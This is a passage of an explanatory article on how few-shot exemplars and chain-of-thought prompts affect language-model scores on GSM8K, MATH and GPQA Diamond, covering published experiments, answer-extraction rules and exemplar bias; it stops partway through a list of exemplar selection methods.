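# Few-shot examples and chain-of-thought prompts on math and science benchmarks: how the choice of examples can bias a model's answers

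## What are chain-of-thought prompts and few-shot exemplars, and how is a benchmark scored with them?

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Evaluators using the same benchmark ask more or less the same questions, but the text around the questions varies much more. An evaluator can send a question alone, ask the model to reason before answering, or put a few solved questions before the one being asked, and this choice can change the same model's score.

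An exemplar, also called an example or demonstration, is a solved question placed in the prompt before the real one. Zero-shot prompting uses no exemplars, few-shot prompting uses a small number, and 5-shot prompting uses five. These terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. Its few-shot condition used as many demonstrations as would fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100, while its zero-shot condition gave only a plain-language instruction. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added reasoning to the exemplars in the form of a chain of thought (CoT), a series of written steps that leads to the final answer.

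### One problem, four prompts

Here is an invented problem in the style of GSM8K, a widely used set of school math questions, formatted for each of the four main prompt types.

| Prompt type | Text that goes to the model |
| --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | Question: A bakery fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon. How many rolls remain? Answer: |
| Zero-shot CoT | Question: A bakery fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon. How many rolls remain? Answer: Let's think step by step. |
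| Few-shot, answers only | Question: A library owns 40 novels. It lends out 15 and then buys 3 boxes of 6 novels each. How many novels does it have on its shelves? Answer: The answer is 43. Question: A bakery fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon. How many rolls remain? Answer: |
| Few-shot CoT | Question: A library owns 40 novels. It lends out 15 and then buys 3 boxes of 6 novels each. How many novels does it have on its shelves? Answer: After lending, the library has 40 − 15 = 25 novels. The boxes hold 3 × 6 = 18. 25 + 18 = 43. The answer is 43. Question: A bakery fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon. How many rolls remain? Answer: |

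(The right answer is 22. The few-shot rows carry one exemplar to save space, which strictly makes them one-shot; Wei and colleagues used eight for most of their math tests.)

The two few-shot rows differ only in the middle of the exemplar. The answers-only version goes straight from the question to "The answer is 43", so the most natural continuation after the bakery question is also an answer with no working. In the CoT version, the natural continuation is arithmetic about trays and rolls. Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an answers-only exemplar, the model wrote 27. When the same exemplar included its reasoning, the model worked through the subtraction and addition and reached the correct answer, 9.

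The first row of the table is also direct prompting, which means giving the model only the question, with no exemplars and no instruction to reason. Some studies use the term differently. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the "Direct" prompt tells the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking". The study also had a default condition with no added instruction, in which most models still wrote out some short reasoning. The gain from "think step by step" over the "Direct" prompt is therefore a gain over a prompt that forbids reasoning, and it may be larger than the gain over the question alone, which is what a user would ordinarily type.

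### In-context learning

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training, so it adjusts them again. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 7,500 school math problems, going through the whole set 20 times and updating the weights as they went. The models kept what they had learned, whatever the next prompt contained.

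Exemplars influence a model's answers without changing its weights. A model assigns probabilities to possible continuations given all the text so far. If *q* is the question, *e₁* to *eₖ* are the exemplars and *y* is the continuation, the model generates *y* from P(*y* | *q*) with a zero-shot prompt and from P(*y* | *e₁*, …, *eₖ*, *q*) with a few-shot prompt. P is the same function in both cases and only the text it is conditioned on differs, so the exemplars have no effect on a later prompt that omits them. Researchers call this effect of exemplars in-context learning, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests reading it as a form of pattern completion.

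Researchers only partly understand why a frozen network can learn from exemplars. Most current models consist of stacked blocks, each with a self-attention layer, which draws in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward layer. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation. They prove that running such a block with some context gives the same output as running it without the context but with a small change to the feed-forward weights. This change is a way to describe the computation for that prompt, and the stored weights do not change. In this sense, exemplars act like very brief, temporary training.

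A model conditions on everything in the exemplars, and nothing in the prompt marks which features matter. The bakery prompt is meant to show that the model should solve the problem and end with the number, but it also shows two-digit answers and solutions of about three steps. Exemplar bias is a systematic change in a model's answers caused by features like these, which have no bearing on the question. It is called answer-pattern bias when the feature is which letters or positions hold the exemplars' correct answers. It's easy to create the conditions for answer-pattern bias by accident. In a 2026 lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert gives a sample few-shot prompt with two solved multiple-choice questions, one about a right triangle and one about the symbol for sodium. The correct option for both is (A), but the answer to the question that follows, on a theorem about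 continuous functions, is (C).

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How much a model needs exemplars depends on how its makers trained it.

A base model has learned only to continue text. If it is given the bakery question alone, an answer is just one of several plausible continuations. Another is a second question, because the web has many lists of word problems in which one question often follows another. Exemplars address this by creating a document in which every question is followed by an answer in a fixed format. Lambert explains that this is why evaluators of base models came to use three to eight or more exemplars. The standard set-ups were 8-shot for GSM8K and 5-shot for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects.

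An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been further trained to follow requests. Part of this training is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between responses to steer the model. The extra training teaches the model to answer questions without being shown examples, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* credits RLHF in particular with improving this zero-shot ability. Evaluators took a while to adjust. Lambert recalls that the team behind Tülu 3, an open instruction-tuned model, still mixed zero-shot and few-shot tests in the summer of 2024.

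Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce long reasoning before they answer, so these models think step by step even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. Some products let the user switch this reasoning on and off. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard for a graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.55% with its thinking mode off, using about 2,000 tokens per question, and 85.86% with it on, using about 10,500.

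The boundaries between the three kinds of model are blurry, since many instruction-tuned models also reason briefly by default. But the three kinds respond to the same prompt differently enough that a claim like "exemplars help on GSM8K" means little unless the reader knows which kind was tested.

### The tests: GSM8K, MATH and GPQA Diamond

GSM8K is the easiest of the three tests. Cobbe and colleagues had human writers compose about 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and judged that a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total (24 in May, 72 altogether). The answer is a number, not a choice from a list, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training questions, from which evaluators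 can draw exemplars, and 1,319 test questions. According to the card, workers solved one another's problems again, the team repaired or threw out those that led to disagreement, and a later check on a smaller sample still found disagreement on 1.7%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier clean-up had missed, and some of the faults cause a correct response to be marked wrong.

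MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. The answer can be a fraction, a polynomial or some other expression, and every reference solution uses a LaTeX command to put it in a box. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked math got 40% and a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

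Written reasoning improved accuracy in one of the two papers and reduced it in the other. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights to solve GSM8K problems in full sentences, and it got 20.6% right. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it got 5.2%. On MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse when they generated a solution before answering. This is probably because steps help only when most of them are right, and models that failed more than nine in ten competition problems were mostly writing wrong steps, though neither paper tested this explanation. Both results come from fine-tuned models that predate chain-of-thought prompting, but they are an early sign that reasoning can hurt as well as help.

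GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Its questions were written to be hard to answer with a web search, and each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Evaluators most often report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Meincke and colleagues describe as PhD-level material in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Vals AI, a question was included in this subset if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would make the states distinguishable. A state's energy is uncertain by roughly Planck's reduced constant divided by its lifetime, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. Vals AI prints this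 question in two prompts with the options in a different order, so the correct answer is (C) in one and (D) in the other.

Artificial Analysis, another firm that tests models independently, reports in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that PhD experts score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. The 65% probably describes a wider pool of GPQA questions, since experts should score higher on a subset picked for the questions they got right.

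The size of a test limits how small an effect it can detect. If we treat the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is one half.

| Test | Test questions | Form of answer | Weight of one question (percentage points) | Standard error at 50% accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
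| GSM8K | 1,319 | a number | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 5,000 | an expression in a box | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| MATH, 500-question subset | 500 | an expression in a box | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | one letter of four | 0.5 | 3.6 |

Comparing two prompts on the same questions is somewhat more precise than this, because the difficulty of the questions cancels out. But a gap of two percentage points on GPQA Diamond is four questions, and rerunning the test can move the score by about that much. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, ran their tests three times each on 14 models and found a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, compared with 0.25 on MATH.

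### Two ways of scoring

The older method never lets the model write anything. The evaluator feeds in the question with its options, stops just before the answer, and reads off the probability the model gives to each option, either as a letter or as the full text of the answer. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. Suppose the probabilities for the next token are 0.30 for C, 0.28 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.10 for D and the rest for everything else. The model has chosen C. If the option is a longer string, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

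log P(*o* | prompt) = Σₜ log P(*oₜ* | prompt, *o₁*, …, *oₜ₋₁*)

Lambert describes this log-likelihood scoring as the standard for tests during pretraining, when models could not always produce an answer in a clean format. It involves no sampling, so the same model and prompt should give the same result every time. But it needs a list of options, which GSM8K and MATH do not have, and it leaves no room for a chain of thought. An irrelevant feature of the exemplars could also change the answer. In the example above, a run of exemplars with the answer A would need to shift only a little probability to change the model's answer from C to A.

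The other method is to let the model generate a full response and then find the final answer in it, using a rule called answer extraction. For GPQA, Vals AI searches the output for a few set phrases, such as "answer is" followed by a letter in parentheses, so both of its prompts ask the model to end with a sentence in that form. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a recent example of the rules for the two math tests. On GSM8K, the program parses the number in the response and compares it with the number in the key. On MATH, it first puts both expressions into a standard form, but it still fails to recognize some answers that are mathematically equivalent to the key. An exemplar can help here simply by showing the format. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) uses a prompt with one small solved integral, whose stated purpose is to get the answer into a box where the program will find it. A model that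 knows the answer but writes it some other way can lose the point, so exemplars may raise scores partly by making answers easier for the program to find.

Extraction also doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty steps gets full marks. This seems to be uncommon, at least on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct responses by LaMDA 137B, a Google model that predates reasoning models, and found that only two had reached the answer by coincidence.

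Evaluators then have to decide how to score responses that differ from run to run or never finish. Cobbe and colleagues took one response per question from their fine-tuned models at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Reasoning models generally do better with some randomness. Meincke and colleagues asked every GPQA question 25 times under each prompt and scored the answers in several ways. A question that a model gets right 15 times out of 25 counts as 0.6 in the average, as a pass by majority, and as a failure if all 25 answers must be right. A prompt can raise one of these measures and lower another. *Auditing the Judge* set aside 1,682 of 63,876 records, including responses that broke off before the end. Marking unfinished responses wrong instead would lower the score for the same outputs, especially for prompts that lead to long reasoning.

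By late 2026 the strongest models score close to the maximum on these tests. OpenAI reports 96.0% on GPQA Diamond in *GPT-6 Astra*, Vals AI has retired both GPQA Diamond and its MATH subset as saturated, and the leaderboard CodeSOTA lists several models at about 99% on GSM8K. A model that scores 96% misses only eight GPQA Diamond questions, so a better prompt can improve almost nothing. The effect of a prompt shows up in models whose scores have room to rise or fall, such as the May 2024 GPT-4o, which got 49.9% on GPQA in OpenAI's *simple-evals*, so most of the useful evidence about exemplars comes from older or smaller models.

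## How much did worked examples help at first, and which part of an example did the work?

Worked examples became well known in 2022, before there were reasoning models. Researchers had base models and the first instruction-tuned ones, and even the largest got at most about one in five GSM8K questions right when they had to answer immediately. A better prompt could triple that share. Effects this large also let researchers test which part of an example was helping.

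### Eight solved problems

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand, without tuning them, and placed the same eight before every question on four of their five math tests. The baseline prompt gave the same problems with only their answers. They took one response per question, at temperature zero, from five families of models. These are the GSM8K scores of the largest model in each family.

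| Model | Kind | Exemplars with answers only | Exemplars with reasoning | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL2 20B | base | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | dialogue model | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-3 175B (text-davinci-002) | instruction-tuned | 15.6% | 46.9% | 31.3 |
| PaLM 540B | base | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39.0 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | base, for code | 19.7% | 63.1% | 43.4 |

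(Other papers of the time often quote 58.1% for PaLM.)

The gain depended on the model's size. Examples with written-out reasoning tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, from 9.6% to 29.9%, but lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 4.9% to 4.1% and that of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 4.0% to 2.4%. The small models imitated the examples, writing fluent steps that made no sense. The examples also didn't help on one-step problems, which need little reasoning. The largest GPT-3's score on these fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

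A worked solution differs from a bare answer in several ways at once, so Wei and colleagues ran three controls to separate them. One tested whether the model only needed to write down the right equation. With exemplars that gave just an equation before the answer, LaMDA 137B scored 5.4%, slightly below its answers-only baseline of 6.5%. PaLM 540B showed much the same pattern across the controls. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20, and the model has to find his total. With equation-only exemplars, LaMDA mixed up the minutes with the points and answered 6. With full exemplars, it worked out 5 points for the second half and 9 in total.

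The second control tested whether the benefit came only from giving the model more tokens to compute with. It replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation, and the model scored 6.4%. The last control tested whether the reasoning text only helped the model recall useful knowledge from training. Its exemplars gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, and the model scored 6.1%.

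This last result is the most informative because the prompt contained the same reasoning as the successful one, but after the answer instead of before it, and gave no improvement. A model generates text from left to right, so steps that come after an answer can't change it. The exemplars helped because they led the model to write out its own steps before giving a number.

### Who wrote the examples, and in what order

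Two of Wei's co-authors independently wrote their own reasoning for the same eight problems. LaMDA scored 15.5% with one version and 17.6% with the other, compared with 14.3% with the original. When the original annotator rewrote the solutions more concisely, the score was 11.1%. With three random sets of examples from GSM8K's training questions, which crowd workers had solved, LaMDA scored 12.6% to 12.7%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a particular style, and every version did beat the 6.5% baseline by a good margin. But the gap between the best and worst versions is 6.5 points, almost as large as the 7.8 points LaMDA gained from the original reasoning.

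The order of the exemplars hardly mattered on GSM8K, where shuffling them gave a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It mattered much more on a toy task in which a coin starts heads up, various people flip it or don't, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. LaMDA scored about 50%, which is chance, when the exemplars gave only answers. Adding the original annotator's reasoning raised its score to 99.6%, while the other two versions of the reasoning raised it to only 77.5% and 71.4%. With the weakest set, the standard deviation across orders was 11.1 points. Wei and colleagues suspect that several exemplars in a row with the same answer pushed the model towards that answer, which would make this an early case of answer-pattern bias.

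On one task, success depended on who wrote the exemplars. Two of the paper's co-authors tried to write exemplars that would teach a model to reverse a list of five items, and both failed. A third wrote a set with which the model solved the task perfectly.

### One sentence instead of eight examples

If exemplars help by getting the model to write steps, a plain request might have the same effect. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by calling the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first, adds that reasoning, and ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The scoring program then takes the first number in the reply. The second call sets the format of the answer, which exemplars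 would otherwise do.

| GSM8K prompt | text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | PaLM 540B (base) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Eight exemplars, answers only | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Two exemplars with reasoning | 41.3% | not reported |
| Eight exemplars with reasoning | 48.7% | 56.9% |
| Eight exemplars with reasoning, plus the sentence | 51.5% | not reported |

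On GSM8K, eight exemplars with reasoning raised text-davinci-002's accuracy about 38 points above the zero-shot prompt, and the single sentence without exemplars raised it 30 points. For PaLM, the gains were about 44 and 30 points. So the sentence alone produced most of the exemplars' gain in both an instruction-tuned model and a base model.

The exemplars still added 8 points on one model and 14 on the other. Some of this gain may come from showing the model where to end a solution. Kojima and colleagues read outputs on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. Without exemplars, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then continued with unnecessary steps and changed it to a wrong one. At other times it only rephrased the question.

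Accuracy depended on the exact wording of the prompt. On MultiArith, adding "Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. The shorter "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%.

### Longer and shorter solutions

If exemplars help by getting a model to write out steps, exemplars with more steps might get it to write out more. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) picked the eight GSM8K training questions whose solutions had the most steps, averaging 9.0, compared with 3.4 for the hand-written exemplars of Wei and colleagues. The exemplars with more steps raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 48.1% to 55.4% and Codex's from 61.0% to 66.6%. Eight randomly chosen training questions gave 49.7% and 60.4%, so the improvement didn't come from taking exemplars from the same source as the test.

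Longer solutions also make a longer prompt, so Fu and colleagues used 200 held-out questions to test whether prompt length explained the gain. A prompt with eight exemplars of nine steps each scored 58.5%, while one with 24 exemplars of three steps each, and so the same total number of steps, scored 51%. That difference of 15 questions is probably real. The evidence that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text is much weaker, because eight exemplars chosen for the length of their text, with fewer steps, scored 57%, only three questions behind. The experiment doesn't really show which of the two raised the score. On the same 200 questions, changing the label "Q:" to "Question:" raised the score by 4 points, not far short of the 5.5 points that the complex exemplars had added.

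It is also unclear which questions benefited. Fu and colleagues write that the gain came mostly on questions with few steps, but according to a figure caption in the same paper, the gain on GSM8K came on the harder questions. They do show that complex exemplars, which contain longer reasoning, led the models to write longer solutions. The accuracy gain needed a large model. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, scored 21.0% with both complex and random exemplars.

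*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) found contrary evidence the same year. It replaced the usual GSM8K exemplars with training questions that had shorter solutions. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 52.4% for GPT-3 and from 53.2% to 56.2% for PaLM 540B, but fell from 65.6% to 62.5% for Codex. The other paper had reported a gain of about 7 points from longer solutions on roughly the same GPT-3 model that gained 5.5 points from shorter ones here.

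Both papers changed the questions in the exemplars along with the length of the solutions, so either gain could come from questions that happened to work well. A concise rewrite by Annotator A, Wei and colleagues' name for the writer of the original set, is a cleaner comparison because it kept the same questions. The concise version scored 3 points lower, but this result covers only LaMDA, a weak model on this test. The 2022 experiments don't settle how long an exemplar's reasoning should be.

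### Did the examples have to be right?

If exemplars work by teaching the model how to do the task, wrong ones should do harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with exemplars that had answers but no reasoning. The tests used 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The models had 774 million to 175 billion weights, nearly all were base models, and each prompt had 16 exemplars. In the test condition, the researchers replaced every exemplar's answer with one drawn at random from the possible answers.

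Giving the exemplars random answers lowered accuracy by an average of only 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and these exemplars still beat having none. Accuracy fell more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, when the exemplars' input text came from an unrelated source. Using random English words as the answers lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points for models that had to predict the answer from the text. Exemplars that didn't pair text with answers were about as good as none, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that the exemplars mainly showed the model what the inputs look like, what the possible answers are and how the two are laid out, and that the model already knew from its training how to match inputs to answers.

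The result is much narrower than the summary people sometimes give, that "the content of the examples doesn't matter". The losses were averages over many datasets, and in the worst case a model with 6 billion weights lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases. The study did not cover tasks like GSM8K, where the model writes its own solution. It also gives little evidence about answer-pattern bias, because the answers in the multiple-choice exemplars were phrases, not letters, and each score was an average over several random draws, which would mostly cancel the effect of one lopsided set of answers.

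In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GSM8K and to exemplars with reasoning. They rewrote the solutions in all eight exemplars so that the steps made no sense. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

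On 800 GSM8K questions, text-davinci-002 scored 48.5% when the examples in the prompt had valid reasoning steps, 39.5% when the steps were invalid and 15.4% when the examples gave only answers. Its solutions after the invalid examples looked like ordinary ones, and when the final answer was right, the steps were nearly always sound. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had learned to reason in training and that the examples mostly showed it what form the output should take.

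The paper describes the loss from invalid steps as small, since the model kept more than 80% of its score. But the model would have scored 15.4% without any reasoning in the exemplars, so it is better to compare the loss with the gain from adding reasoning. Invalid steps removed about a quarter of that gain. The loss is also too large to be noise. On 196 questions, exactly one of the two prompts produced the right answer, and it was the prompt with valid exemplars on 134 of them and the one with invalid exemplars on 62. If the prompts were equally good, a split that uneven would be about five standard deviations from the expected one.

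The invalid exemplars still used the numbers in the question, stayed on the subject of chocolates, moved from one step to the next in a plausible order and ended with the correct answer. So the experiment shows that the logic of the steps was not the main reason the examples helped, but it leaves open how much the rest of the content mattered.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that PaLM 62B, a base model, was similarly robust to errors in its exemplars on GSM8K. It solved 27.4% of problems with ordinary exemplars that included reasoning, 24.4% when the exemplars contained false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7, and 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers. It solved 10.1% in their "direct" condition, which corresponds to exemplars with answers only.

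The same researchers also found that wrong content greatly lowered accuracy on a task where the model judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line". A correct exemplar says that Murray plays basketball and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball, so the answer is yes. With correct exemplars, PaLM 62B scored 93.7%. When the exemplars assigned the activities to the wrong sports, it scored 46.0%, slightly worse than a coin toss and far below the 71.1% it scored with exemplars that gave only answers. This is probably because the model could fall back on its own arithmetic when it saw a false sum, whereas in the sports task the false statement was the whole argument, so a model that imitated it would get the wrong answer.

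### Relevance, order and words

Wang and colleagues then changed the order and relevance of the solutions. They shuffled the pieces of each solution, so that Leah's total appeared before the numbers used to calculate it. They also wrote solutions that were in order but about something else. The question about Leah's chocolates now came with a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair, which used different numbers and ended in 21 instead of 39. They ran all the versions on four models.

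| GSM8K exemplars | PaLM (base) | text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | Flan-PaLM (instruction-tuned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 15.0% | 15.4% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Valid reasoning | 37.0% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Invalid steps | 31.8% | 39.5% | 51.5% | 64.4% |
| Steps out of order | 24.1% | 23.1% | 31.0% | 64.2% |
| Irrelevant steps | 16.4% | 11.0% | 16.2% | 64.5% |

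On the first three models, shuffled steps lowered accuracy far more than invalid ones, and irrelevant steps removed nearly all of the gain. On text-davinci-002, examples with irrelevant steps did worse than answers alone. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the solutions that this model wrote after irrelevant exemplars, and 15 of them were irrelevant too. Many were about the same few subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. This is a clear case of exemplar bias, in which the model copied the exemplars' pattern of giving solutions unrelated to the question.

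An exemplar's reasoning can be partly irrelevant to its question. When the researchers changed only the numbers, text-davinci-002 scored 27.5%, and when they changed only the wording, it scored 32.8%. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found a similar effect on PaLM 62B, where the score fell from 27.4% to 16.6% when the people and objects in the reasoning no longer matched those in the question. With exemplars whose reasoning was only an equation, the score was 10.0%, no better than with answers alone, in line with the equation-only control on LaMDA. Exemplars with the words but no equations kept most of the gain, at 21.5%. The words supply facts that the question leaves out. Asked how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have, the model answered 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 when it had seen only equations. With full exemplars, it included the number of legs each animal has and got 48.

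Exemplars from the wrong task do similar harm. When Kojima and colleagues put solved general-knowledge questions, with their reasoning, before the MultiArith problems, text-davinci-002 scored 27.0%. It scored 88.2% with math exemplars and 78.7% with no exemplars but a request to think step by step. The general-knowledge questions were multiple-choice, and MultiArith is not. On AQUA-RAT, an algebra test that is also multiple-choice, the same exemplars did much less damage. The model scored 31.9% with them and 39.0% with matching exemplars. This suggests that the model was picking up the form of the answer as well as the form of the reasoning.

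The content of worked examples therefore did matter for most models of 2022. On GSM8K, an example could contain bad logic and wrong arithmetic and still provide most of the benefit, as long as its reasoning addressed its own question, in words and in a sensible order.

Flan-PaLM was the exception. It is PaLM with further training on many tasks, including arithmetic problems with written reasoning, and none of the changes to the reasoning made a real difference to its score. It scored 64.5% after the solution about Patricia's hair and 63.8% after the correct one. With answers-only exemplars, it gave bare answers too, and its score fell to 21.8%. Including reasoning in the exemplars therefore helped Flan-PaLM, but the content of that reasoning had almost no effect.

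## Do exemplars still raise scores on GSM8K and MATH?

Like Flan-PaLM, most instruction-tuned models since 2022 have been trained on written solutions, so the large gains that Wei and colleagues measured may no longer apply. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this broadly on GSM8K and MATH in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They conclude that strong instruction-tuned models do about as well or better without exemplars, and that part of the exemplars' apparent advantage came from how programs score the answers.

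The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and Mistral's Ministral 8B. All were instruction-tuned, because in early trials the base models often repeated themselves or didn't follow instructions. Each model answered every test question once per prompt, with greedy decoding (temperature zero).

Every prompt contained the instruction "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}", where `\boxed{}` is the LaTeX command that draws a box. "Zero-shot" in this study therefore means zero-shot CoT with a format instruction. The study tests whether adding exemplars to that instruction raises scores, which is harder than raising them above those for the bare question.

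### The last number in the output

Cheng and colleagues first found a scoring problem. Two open-source evaluation frameworks, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, graded GSM8K by taking the last number in a response as the model's answer. This works if the response ends with the answer. The study's eight exemplars, written by Wei and colleagues, all end with "So the answer is" and a boxed number, and a model that has seen them tends to end its response the same way.

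A model without exemplars also puts its answer in the box, as instructed, but it may keep writing. Suppose it correctly answers the bakery problem with \boxed{22} rolls, then adds the check 22 + 50 = 72. The script takes 72 as the answer and marks the correct solution wrong.

When the scoring script took the last number in a response as the answer, few-shot prompts consistently beat zero-shot ones. Cheng and colleagues then changed the script to take the number inside the box, and zero-shot moved ahead of every few-shot setting. This comparison is a little unfair because they rescored only the zero-shot responses. Rescoring would probably have helped the few-shot responses less, since most already ended with the answer. The paper's later experiments are better evidence because they use the corrected script throughout.

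Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, give a more extreme case. They drew exemplars at random from the GSM8K training set, where every solution ends with four hash signs and the answer, and averaged the results over ten draws. They then extracted answers from the same model solutions using both a rule that looked for the hash signs followed by a number and a further prompt that asked the model to return only its final answer.

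| Exemplars | Qwen2.5-7B, hash-sign rule | Qwen2.5-7B, model asked for its answer | Llama-3.1-8B, hash-sign rule | Llama-3.1-8B, model asked for its answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% | 10.6% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% | 51.6% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% | 72.9% | 80.2% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% | 78.4% | 79.8% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% | 78.8% | 79.3% |

(Both models are instruction-tuned.)

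The hash-sign columns greatly overstate how much Qwen learns from exemplars. Its score there rises from 3% to 81%, mostly because the extra exemplars taught it to write the hash signs. With one exemplar, 96.5% of its responses had no answer in the expected format. Its solutions to the math problems were about equally good throughout, and got slightly worse with 16 exemplars.

MATH has a similar problem, because a program has to decide whether two LaTeX expressions are equal. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, ran two graders on the same outputs for the 500-question subset. With the standard grader, the base version of Qwen3-8B beat the instruction-tuned version by 12.4 points. With Math-Verify, both scored 83.0%. Neither grader is fully reliable. Math-Verify failed to match two LaTeX spellings of the fraction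 1/4, and both graders rejected a plain "C" where the key had the letter in parentheses. Grading differences like these could produce a gap of a few points between two prompts on MATH.

### Masked, selected and noisy exemplars

If exemplars mainly show the model how to end a response, most of their content should be unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by replacing parts of the eight exemplars with "xxx". They first masked the questions, then also the solutions except for the closing phrase "So the answer is", and finally everything. Accuracy fell at each step but reached the zero-shot level only when everything was masked, so the closing phrase helped even without a question or a solution.

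These tests used the old last-number rule, so their zero-shot scores are artificially low. They are good evidence about which parts of an exemplar help a response end with its answer, but they can't show whether the masked parts also helped the model reason.

The paper's tests of reasoning use the corrected script. Cheng and colleagues picked eight exemplars from the training set with each of several published methods:

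- Complexity-based selection takes the questions with the longest solutions, as Fu and colleagues did.
- TopK takes the questions most similar to the test question.
- MMR also looks for similar questions, but avoids ones that resemble the exemplars it has already chosen.
- Fast-Votek looks for a diverse set, and DPP for one that is both diverse and of high quality.
- EXPLORA compares whole sets of exemplars without relying on the model's confidence.

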